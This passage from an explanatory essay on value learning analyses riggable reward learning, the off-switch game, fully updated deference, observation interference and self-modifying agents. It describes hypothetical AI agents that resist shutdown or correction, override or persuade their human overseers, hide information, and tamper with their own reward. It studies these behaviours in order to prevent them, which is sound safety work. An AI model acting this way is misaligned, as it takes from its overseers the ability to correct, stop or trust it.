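These "true" rewards depend on Armstrong and colleagues' stipulation that the mother's answer is correct. This favours the comparison robot, which always pursues whatever the mother would say. Nothing else in the gridworld makes her a better guide than the father. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard robot would earn its full 5.2 when all four pairs are equally likely, and a robot that went to the mother would earn only 2.25. The stipulation doesn't affect the case where the robot refuses to ask, because both parents would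 say "doctor". It also doesn't affect the waste in the case of the pointless question, because the detour reduces the reward by the same amount under either reward function.

In the experiments, a standard training method found these policies in a tiny world that the researchers built to bring them out. The experiments don't show how common the policies would be elsewhere, and Armstrong and colleagues propose further tests on widely used benchmark problems.

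### The case for the agent

The child's behaviour looks less irrational if one treats as its goal the single function that results from folding the learning process and its candidates together:

R^ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

With the penalty, this function gives 9 if the mother says "banker", 0 if she says "doctor", 10 if the father says "banker" and 1 if he says "doctor". The function never changes, and the child chooses the action that maximizes the function's expected value.

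The classic argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences never run in a circle.
- **Continuity:** small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse its preferences.
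- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms of expected utility behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some function of outcomes. Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of one fixed function satisfies all four. The child does this, with complete histories as its outcomes, so it breaks none of the axioms. Levine points out that an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer than it began, but nobody can exploit the child in this way.

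Armstrong and colleagues accept that one cannot tell from R^ρ whether the learning process behind it was riggable. They say their paper is about whether a learning process is bad, not whether the agent's behaviour is flawed. Suppose the designers of another child gave it R^ρ as its only reward function from the start. It makes every choice the original child makes, including asking its mother at a cost. But its learning process always yields the same reward function, so nothing it does can influence the result. It also sacrifices nothing, because its only candidate reward function gives 9 to asking the mother and 1 to asking the father.

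Whether an agent has sacrificed reward with certainty therefore depends on how one divides R^ρ into candidates and a rule for choosing between them. Observing the agent cannot settle this. Levine describes a similar limit on inferring goals from behaviour, because the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

Consistency is a weak defence, though, because when the outcomes are complete histories, every policy maximises the expected value of some function. One such function gives 1 to each history in which the agent always acted as the policy prescribes, and 0 to all the others. A robot that walks into a wall on every run therefore also satisfies the axioms. Satisfying them shows that the child is consistent, but not that anybody, including the child, has reason to care about R^ρ.

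### Testing the dominance argument

The argument that the child is irrational has three premises and relies on dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that turns out better in every possible state of the world.

1. The child's reward function will turn out to be either R_B or R_D.
2. If it is R_B, asking the father is better, by 10 to 9.
3. If it is R_D, asking the father is better, by 1 to 0.
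4. Therefore, asking the father is better.

The first premise is true, because every answer selects one of the two reward functions. The second and third are true if each uses a single reward function to compare the two acts. But the child will have R_B only if it asks its mother. If it asked its father, it would have R_D, so the comparison of 10 with 9 includes a reward, calculated with R_B, that the child could never receive.

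In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament to show how an argument of this form can fail. Either there will be a war or there won't, and a country might be better off disarmed in both cases. But it doesn't follow that the country should disarm, because disarming could make war much more likely. Suppose the country values peace at 100 if it is disarmed and 90 if it is armed, and war at 10 if it is disarmed and 0 if it is armed. If war is 80% likely when the country disarms and 10% likely when it arms, disarming has an expected value of 28 and arming has an expected value of 81.

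Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) avoids this problem by giving each state a probability that does not depend on the act. Jeffrey's theory instead weights each result by its probability given the act. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that Jeffrey originally wanted a theory that covers cases in which states depend on acts and uses no causal concepts. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, considers covering these cases an improvement on Savage. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, calls such arguments "spurious" and proposes that their premises do not logically commit anyone to the conclusion. On that view, one can accept everything the table shows about the child without having to agree that it should ask its father.

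In the child's case, asking the mother makes R_B certain and asking the father makes R_D certain, so Jeffrey's method compares 9 with 1 and recommends asking the mother. Causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they bring about, also recommends asking her. As Joyce (2009) explains, its states are "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies how the things an agent cares about might depend on what the agent does. For the child, the only such hypothesis with any probability is that the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and whichever answer the child hears would become its goal. Under that hypothesis, asking the mother is better.

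Now suppose instead that the child has a fixed aptitude, which makes R_B the right reward function with probability p whichever parent it asks. Asking the father has an expected reward of 10p + (1 − p) = 9p + 1, and asking the mother has an expected reward of 9p. Asking the father is better by exactly 1 for every p. Here the dominance argument is sound, and a child that gave up reward to ask its mother would be making a mistake.

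The dispute therefore depends on whether the child discovers its reward or creates it. The forum bot in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* tells users the password, and so makes true what it was supposed to find out. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggests that each "possible world" should specify what would happen under every strategy the agent might follow, and thinks the problem then seems to go away. It does, provided that each world also specifies which utility function is correct, because the agent could then no longer change that by asking or not asking. The dominance argument would be valid under that condition, but the suggestion doesn't supply a fact about which utility function is correct.

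*Learning and manipulating learning* questions whether observation could supply one. It argues that facts about the world do not establish anyone's preferences without an assumption about how the two are connected, and compares this to Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. Philosophers disagree about a similar question for people. The Desire-as-Belief thesis, formulated by David Lewis, holds that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. If the child's goals were beliefs of this kind, choosing a parent could change what it believed about banking but not whether banking was good. *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that such links between desire and belief can fit with Bayesian decision theory, as long as the content of claims about value is not fixed.

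### Predictable changes of mind

A critic can also object to what the child believes, whatever one thinks of its choice. By conservation of expected evidence, nobody can expect an honest inquiry to push a belief in a particular direction. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from his paper "Belief and the Will" (1984), makes a closely related demand on people's opinions about their own future opinions. If a woman is sure that she will consider rain 60% likely tomorrow morning, she should consider it 60% likely now. For any claim A and any probability r,

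P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

and averaging over the possible values of r shows that her present probability must equal the one she expects to have later. The gridworld robot seems to violate this. It gives R_B and R_D even odds, although it plans to ask its mother and knows that it will then be certain of R_B.

In the discussion of *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, the post's author compares this to a child who knows that its mother would forbid a cookie. The child doesn't consider the cookie wrong until she says so, so it eats the cookie without asking. Another participant replies that a confident prediction of what a person will say about right and wrong is already evidence about right and wrong. The author agrees that the child's way of thinking is foolish, but argues that a designer has to rule it out deliberately, because a rule for updating values need not obey any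 conservation law.

But the reflection principle applies to beliefs about facts, and the probabilities in a riggable process need not be beliefs about any fact. A woman who is about to paint her door red can predict with certainty that she will soon believe it is red. She isn't manipulating her beliefs, because painting the door makes the belief true. *Learning and manipulating learning* similarly argues that if an agent may turn over a tossed coin, the probability that the coin will later show heads is not well defined until the agent decides whether to turn it. The post adds that traditional decision theory always treats the agent's own choices this way.

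An agent can even satisfy the reflection principle and still rig its learning. A child that intends to ask its mother can give R_B probability 1 from the start, like the robot in *Reward function learning* that already intends to pull the cooking lever. Her answer then doesn't change the child's beliefs. The child still chooses to ask her, because the formula for a policy's value uses only the probabilities after complete histories. The child has accurate beliefs about what its parents will say, which career it will pursue and how much reward it will count.

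The difference between learning bad news and making it true also explains a harder case from *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*. An agent is evenly split between valuing one cake and valuing one death. One of the two is easy to produce and the other succeeds only one time in ten, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks a task at random, it has a 0.55 chance of succeeding and an even chance that the result is the valuable one, so it expects 0.275 units of reward. Then it overhears a trusted speaker say that the valuable task is the hard one. It is still evenly split between cake and death, but it can now expect at most 0.1, even if it learns everything else. According to the post, the agent would rather have silenced the speaker.

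Some of the commenters doubt that an agent has reason to avoid hearing bad news, and the arithmetic supports them if the news reports a fact. The agent expects 0.05 after hearing that the valuable task is hard, and would expect 0.5 after hearing that it is easy. These average 0.275, which is what the agent expected beforehand, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. It gains by silencing the speaker only if the speaker's words would make the hard task the valuable one. Checking the probability of each goal separately would miss this incentive, because those probabilities stay at one half throughout.

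*Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* describes other behaviour that such a check would allow. An agent might build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts people's answers and rewires them to give the opposite ones. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, neither robot changes the expected result. The post also equates the principle it criticises with the philosopher Frank Arntzenius's Weak Desire Reflection, which he distinguishes from the corresponding principle for belief. An agent can thus follow the principle for belief while breaking the one for desire, and showing that this is irrational would take a separate argument.

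### Faulty learning or a faulty rule for choosing

If the child is consistent and its beliefs are accurate, the fault must lie in its design, either in the process that gives it a reward function or in the rule by which it uses that function to choose.

Armstrong and colleagues blame the learning process. On this view, "do what the parent you ask tells you" does not describe learning when the child already knows both answers. If the designers change the rule to "do what your mother would say", the child can choose in the same way as before and behave differently. It already knows that she would say "banker", so it asks its father to avoid the penalty, ignores his answer and earns 10. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* gets the same effect by requiring conservation of expected ethics for every pair of actions. An agent that knows a person would answer "cake" must then already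 value cake, and it loses nothing by asking.

The other diagnosis is that the problem lies in the agent's decision rule, which scores each possible future by the reward function the agent would have in that future. Armstrong traces manipulation to a conflict between learning its future values and following its current ones, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the conflict. One commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* considers it more fundamental for an agent not to want to manipulate its learning process than for the process to resist manipulation.

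Suppose the designers keep the original learning process but have the child judge both choices by an even mix of R_B and R_D. Asking the father then scores 5.5 and asking the mother 4.5, so the child asks its father. Any other fixed weighting would lead to the same choice, because asking the father scores higher under both reward functions.

Yet this repair can remove the agent's reason to learn. In *Cake, or death!*, suppose the agent thinks its programmer is equally likely to say cake or death. If it asks, it will follow the answer and either make one cake or cause three deaths. Judged by its present even mix, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Under the original rule, it would value the cake at 1 if told cake and the deaths at 3 if told death, an average of 2, so it would ask.

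## Treating the reward as a fact the agent must find out

Designers can keep both the learning and the usual rule for choosing actions if they define the reward as whatever people actually want and treat people's answers, choices and complaints only as evidence of it. This makes the learning process uninfluenceable, so the agent can't choose itself an easier goal, and it never sacrifices reward with certainty. Supporters claim that this also keeps the agent open to correction, because an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

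### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this claim into a small game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, so the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her. It can act immediately and bypass her oversight (by disabling its off switch, for instance), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision.

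| The robot's choice | If she presses the off switch | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

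Waiting for the human's decision lets the robot take good actions that it would miss by switching itself off, and avoid bad actions that it would take by acting immediately. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, neither of which can be negative. If the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad, both gains are positive, so waiting is strictly better than either alternative. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

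The argument works only if her decision is connected to U. If lightning disabled the robot at random, leaving it running with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which never exceeds the better of acting and switching off. The robot must also be able to learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can never learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that its reward was the average of the candidate reward functions.

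### Why free information does no harm

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

In the theorem, an agent has to choose one of several acts, and can first learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true. Choosing now is worth

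max_f EU(f)

where EU(f) is the expected utility of act f. Learning first is worth

Σ_E P(E) × max_f EU(f | E)

and Good proved that this second quantity is at least as large as the first. To see why, take the act that looks best now and call it f*. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose f*, so its best act after learning E is worth at least EU(f* | E). If one averages this over all the possible propositions, the result is EU(f*), which is what the agent would get by choosing now. The agent gains whenever there is some chance that what it learns will lead it to a better act.

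The theorem needs several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false" when stated without them. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. The act of learning must not itself reduce the agent's utility, and it must not change the agent's options or its utility function.

An agent whose reward depends on the answers it hears violates the last of these assumptions. This explains why the robot in the gridworld of Armstrong and colleagues refused to ask its parents anything when it knew that both would say "doctor". Asking would have removed part of its utility function, so Good's theorem gave it no reason to ask. If the reward is a fact, the utility function stays the same throughout, so the agent no longer has this reason to avoid the truth.

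### A worked case

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never makes a mistake, she approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

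Suppose the robot could instead persuade her to say yes regardless of what she wants. If the reward is a fact, the robot learns nothing from her yes and the action is still harmful one time in five, so persuasion is worth 4. If her answer defines the reward, her yes makes the action worth 10.

| The robot's choice | The reward is a fact | Her answer defines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 4 | 4 |
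| Ask, and do as she says | 8 | 8 |
| Persuade her to say yes, then act | 4 | 10 |

The 4 at the top right depends on the assumption that the original odds stand if nobody answers. The robot maximises expected reward in both columns, and an honest question is worth the same in both. But persuading her would lose 4 units for a robot that treats the reward as a fact and gain 2 for one whose reward comes from her answer.

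### People who make mistakes

People do not always know what is good for them, and they sometimes press the wrong button. If the person in the worked case gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 2, so the robot does better by acting without her.

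*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that lets the person make mistakes about good and bad actions at different rates. (The last term of the stated formula has the wrong probability, but the proof has the right one.) In the worked case, if she refuses a good action with probability g and approves a bad one with probability b, deferring is worth 8(1 − g) − 4b. Deferring therefore beats acting without asking when 2g + b is less than 1. A person who never approves anything harmful is worth consulting even if she refuses almost half of the good proposals. If she approves everything, the robot gets 4 whether it asks her or not.

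Defenders of the approach can reply that a robot *should* overrule people who are usually wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. The example is convincing because we know toddlers are poor judges of driving. But the robot relies on its own estimate of e, and if it wrongly puts its owner's error rate at 40%, it will overrule her as it would the toddler.

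The robot's uncertainty matters more when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more realistic setting, where the person sends signals about her preferences and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate them. If she is not fully rational, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not keep it. But Wängberg and colleagues observe that a very uncertain robot hands over so many decisions that it is of little use.

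### An assistant that knows things the person does not

Even a person who makes no mistakes may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

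| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Their average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4, because legacy code does a lot of good on version 1.0 and little harm on version 2.0. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, even though it wants exactly what she wants.

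The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. She would then run only compatible code, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, makes the best assistant defer *less* often. A very capable assistant may have far more information than it could pass on, so designers can't count on full communication.

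In the file-deletion game, the person is better off when the assistant acts alone, so its behaviour is a problem only if something else has gone wrong. For example, if the assistant had the payoffs wrong, the person couldn't stop the legacy code. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and note that Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed the original result needs this assumption. In the worked case, the robot wouldn't ask a question that reduced the payoff by more than 4 units.

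### Errors in the agent's model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the agent's account of what people want. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One time in ten, a sign error in the agent's program makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

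The faulty agent knows it is uncertain about θ, and it listens to the person to learn more. But it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so nothing she could tell it about θ would change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative whatever orders she gives.

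Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by carrying on and ignores the order to stop. Carey then considers an agent with a hard-coded rule that makes it shut down when told to. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working agent takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky action but stops when told to and earns 0. The expected result is 0.9. This protection still fails if the faulty agent can avoid the stage at which the switch works, since it expects to gain by doing so.

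The theorem about the off-switch game assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about U, given its evidence. The faulty agent lacks them, and more evidence will not lead it to the truth. One could object that any design can fail if its code contains errors. Carey replies that people need an off switch for the times when everything else has failed. The switch should depend on a small component that designers can check, not on the accuracy of the agent's whole model of human preferences. This is a strong argument against using uncertainty as a substitute for an off switch, though it doesn't show that an uncertain agent is worse than one that is certain of the wrong reward.

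### When nothing remains to be learned

The robot defers because of what it expects to learn, so its incentive to defer shrinks as it learns more. Suppose the robot in the worked case has become 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and deferring to a person who never errs is worth 9.9. If the person errs at rate e, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot defers only if e is below about 2%. Previously, it would have tolerated an error rate of up to a third.

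A robot that plans ahead can foresee this, and may prefer to learn everything it can and then decide for itself. If the person presses the wrong button one time in ten, deferring now is worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8. If the robot could learn for certain what she wants by watching her long enough, and then act on that knowledge, it could expect 8. It would then have a reason to stop her from switching it off before it finished learning.

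Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. In the post's example, an AI that is supposed to serve human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask people. But if it is uncertain only about the colour, it can't learn from any answer that people don't want the paperclips.

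A defender can reply that an agent which has really learned what people want no longer needs correcting. If the robot's 99% confidence is justified, its owner has little to gain by overruling it. The reply is correct for such an agent, so the objection depends on Carey's. An agent with a faulty model will also come to expect that it will learn nothing more, and it will stop deferring with the same confidence. Its initial uncertainty gives people some time to correct it, but they still have to give it a set of possibilities that includes the truth.

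### Learning without deferring

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth questions whether an agent will want to learn and whether learning will lead it to defer. Some respectable theories of choice allow an agent to refuse free information. Under risk-weighted expected utility theory, for example, an agent can give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so it may avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading. Agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also prefer not to know.

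An ordinary expected-utility maximiser may also refuse information if it is not certain that it will update correctly. Real machines can at best approximate exact Bayesian updating, because it is so demanding, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that if an agent assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it does best to reject free information. If so, we can't guarantee that such an agent will always accept free information, but the argument doesn't show how often these situations arise.

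Neth's other argument applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's assumptions. It concerns Rob, an AI assistant who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer is sure to be right, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since she approves nine times in ten and the booking is then worth 45 on average. If there is a probability ε that her answer misrepresents what she wants, deferring is worth

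0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

and Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might be mistaken about her own wishes, she might be lying, or Rob might mishear her.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, because deferring commits Rob to doing what Alice says, while learning alone would leave him free to book against her wishes. If he could hear her answer and then decide, he would never expect to lose by listening. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, so noise alone gives an agent no reason to avoid information. But if ε is 2% and Rob is free to decide, he would book the hotel even after Alice said no.

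Neth accepts that Rob is right to do so when his initial beliefs are reasonable, since he then has good reason to think that Alice's refusal was a mistake. But the off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe even if they could not specify their preferences correctly, and specifying reasonable initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Mistakes can also be permanent. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an AI carries out a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange, and does so without asking because it is fairly confident that people would approve.

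### Changing the evidence instead of the reward

Even if the reward is a fact, an agent can interfere with the evidence about it. Suppose the robot in the worked case cannot act unless the person says yes, and suppose it believes that she is wrong 40% of the time. Asking her honestly is now worth 8 − 12 × 0.4 = 3.2, while persuading her to say yes regardless is worth 4. The robot cannot change its reward, but it gains by overriding her judgement. Requiring her approval has given the robot a reason to manipulate her, whereas without that requirement it would have acted alone.

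Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a related problem, in which an assistant affects what a person can see. They say that an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward, but give her a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if she could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first, without knowing the true situation.

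They find that an assistant that shares the person's goals may have three reasons to interfere. If it knows something she doesn't and has no other way to tell her, it can signal it through what it shows and hides. It may hide a fact so that her next choice reveals more about her preferences. And if she makes more mistakes when she has complete information, it may withhold some to make her decision easier.

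The code is the most surprising of these, because it can be the best plan even if the person also plays optimally. It seems to conflict with the principle that information is never harmful. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions. They prove that there is always some best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. The motive to test her preferences disappears if she plays optimally or has a channel for stating them.

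They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Interference leaves her less certain but doesn't give her systematically false beliefs. This is less reassuring for someone who doesn't know the policy. If the assistant sets a thermometer to read 37 degrees as a message, for example, that person might assume 37 degrees is the actual temperature.

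In these games, the assistant's interference serves the person because the assistant has exactly her goals. But an agent with a mistaken model of her could also interfere, and might hide information to protect her from errors she wasn't making. Whether an agent interferes with the evidence therefore depends on what it believes about the people providing that evidence.

### Settling on the wrong reward

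In an uninfluenceable process, the designers have to write the rule that links each environment to a reward function, and the agent can't use its observations to test that rule. If the rule is wrong, the agent can learn everything about its environment and still pursue the wrong goal.

The rule has to include assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that a method which treats human choices as rational may infer the wrong reward function, because people have systematic biases. It also cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) that an agent can't learn anything about a person's reward function without some assumption about how that person is irrational.

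Suppose the robot in the worked case assumes that the person answers wrongly 5% of the time and that her mistakes are independent, but she is polite and says yes to everything. The robot starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the action is good. It calculates that each yes multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so one yes raises its confidence from 80% to 98.7%, and a second raises it to more than 99.9%. The correct figure is still 80%. The robot has not manipulated anyone, and its learning process is uninfluenceable, but asking more questions makes it more confident without giving it any more information about whether the action is good.

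Such an error matters more as the agent becomes more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that maximises a stand-in for the designer's true reward function. This stand-in may come from hand-written code or human feedback. They measure how much information it carries about the true reward, and show that the length of the designer's message limits how much information the designer can convey. Under their conditions, making a highly capable agent safe takes an impractically large amount of information.

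They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a certain threshold. This threshold lies between what an agent would achieve by acting without any information and the generally much worse result of competently pursuing an unrelated goal. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to get a change accepted, let alone do serious damage, but an extremely capable one that maximises a flawed measure of the grid's performance can do far more harm. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces useful results.

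Their result concerns an agent that pursues a *fixed* objective. It does not apply directly to an agent that can still learn about the true reward, but it does describe one that has finished learning and settled on a slightly wrong reward.

### Why amendments at run time invite rigging

If designers can't be sure of their rule, they will want to change it after they have seen the agent at work. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that the power to change it will almost certainly make the process riggable.

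Suppose a household robot starts with reward function R_1, and its owner can replace it with R_2 by typing a command. She will do so if she sees something she doesn't like. Let q(π) be the probability that she types the command when the robot follows policy π. The expected reward function is then

(1 − q(π)) × R_1 + q(π) × R_2 = R_1 + q(π) × (R_2 − R_1)

The process is unriggable only if this is the same for every policy, which requires q(π) to be the same for every policy, since R_1 and R_2 differ. But the owner wants to make amendments in response to what the robot does. If the robot breaks a vase and leaves the pieces on the floor, she might type the command with probability 0.3, but with probability 0 if it hides them. The robot can also unplug the keyboard, or behave badly on purpose if R_2 is easier to satisfy.

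Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward function somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its reward, but one that must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own. The earlier message is secure because nobody can revise it in light of what the agent does, but for the same reason the designers can't correct a mistake they discover later. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if the agent's reward depends on "asking a parent", somebody has to define both "asking" and "parent" beforehand.

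Designers could instead treat the owner's command as evidence about what she has wanted all along. The process would then be uninfluenceable again, but the robot would weigh the command against everything else it believed. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that an action from the worked case is good, and it expects the owner to be wrong 1% of the time. If she tells it to stop, then by Bayes's rule it still considers the action good with probability 0.91 and expects it to be worth about 7.3. It will carry on unless something other than its reward makes it obey.

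## Judging the future by the present reward function

Designers who want to amend a robot's reward function while it works could change how the robot compares possible futures, without changing the learning process. The robot would score every future by its current reward function, rather than the one it would have by then. It would gain nothing by getting itself an easier goal, because it wouldn't use that goal to score futures.

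Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007), a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its code, including its reward function, if it first proves the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber proposed that the program evaluate simulated futures with its existing reward function, so the program is a current-reward agent.

### Three agents that can rewrite their own goals

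Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways for an agent to value a change to itself. In their model, an action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also picks the reward function it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. A reward function here gives a score between 0 and 1 at every step. Later scores count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay, so an agent that scores 1 at every step for ever gets a total of

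1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

and no agent can get more.

Write u_t for the reward function at step t, and h_k for the history up to the end of step k. At step t, each agent maximises an expected sum over all steps k from t onwards:

Hedonistic agent: E_same[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) × u_{k+1}(h_k) ]

Ignorant agent: E_same[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

Realistic agent: E_new[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

E_same is the expected value if the agent's present policy chooses every later action. E_new is the expected value if the agent chooses each later action with the policy it has by then. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the reward function it will have immediately after that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both score every step by their present reward function, but only the realistic agent's forecast includes how a change to itself would alter its behaviour.

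Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its reward to 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 per step on average. A program that always gets 1 has no reason to play well, so suppose its later moves would earn only 0.1 per step under the original chess reward. In the formal model, the program can still make a good move at the step when it changes itself.

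| Agent | Value of carrying on with chess | Value of setting its reward to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to install the function that gives 1 to everything, since its total then reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). After that, its score no longer depends on what it achieves in the world, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it can keep collecting the score. They consider this the most dangerous of the three designs, and warn that reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward received at each step, gives agents the same incentive.

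An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It has no reason to seek or avoid changes to itself, so it might damage its own circuits by accident.

If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original reward function. The agent won't create a successor that would act worse after an observation it considers possible, because doing so would lower its expected total reward. It may still create one that would act badly in situations that never arise. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent keeps its goals if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. That rule would also stop an ignorant agent from modifying itself, whereas the later theorem about the realistic agent holds however the agent breaks ties.

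The theorem rules out tampering with the chess program's reward function, but not with the information that goes into it. A realistic agent might still hack the chessboard software so that it reports wins.

The child who asks its mother because she will say "banker" resembles the hedonistic agent, since both choose a goal for the score it will bring. But the child scores the whole history by the final reward function, so a robot that does the same can cook first and pull the cooking lever afterwards. A hedonistic robot would pull the lever first, because it scores each step by the reward function it has right after that step.

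### Why a realistic agent resists correction

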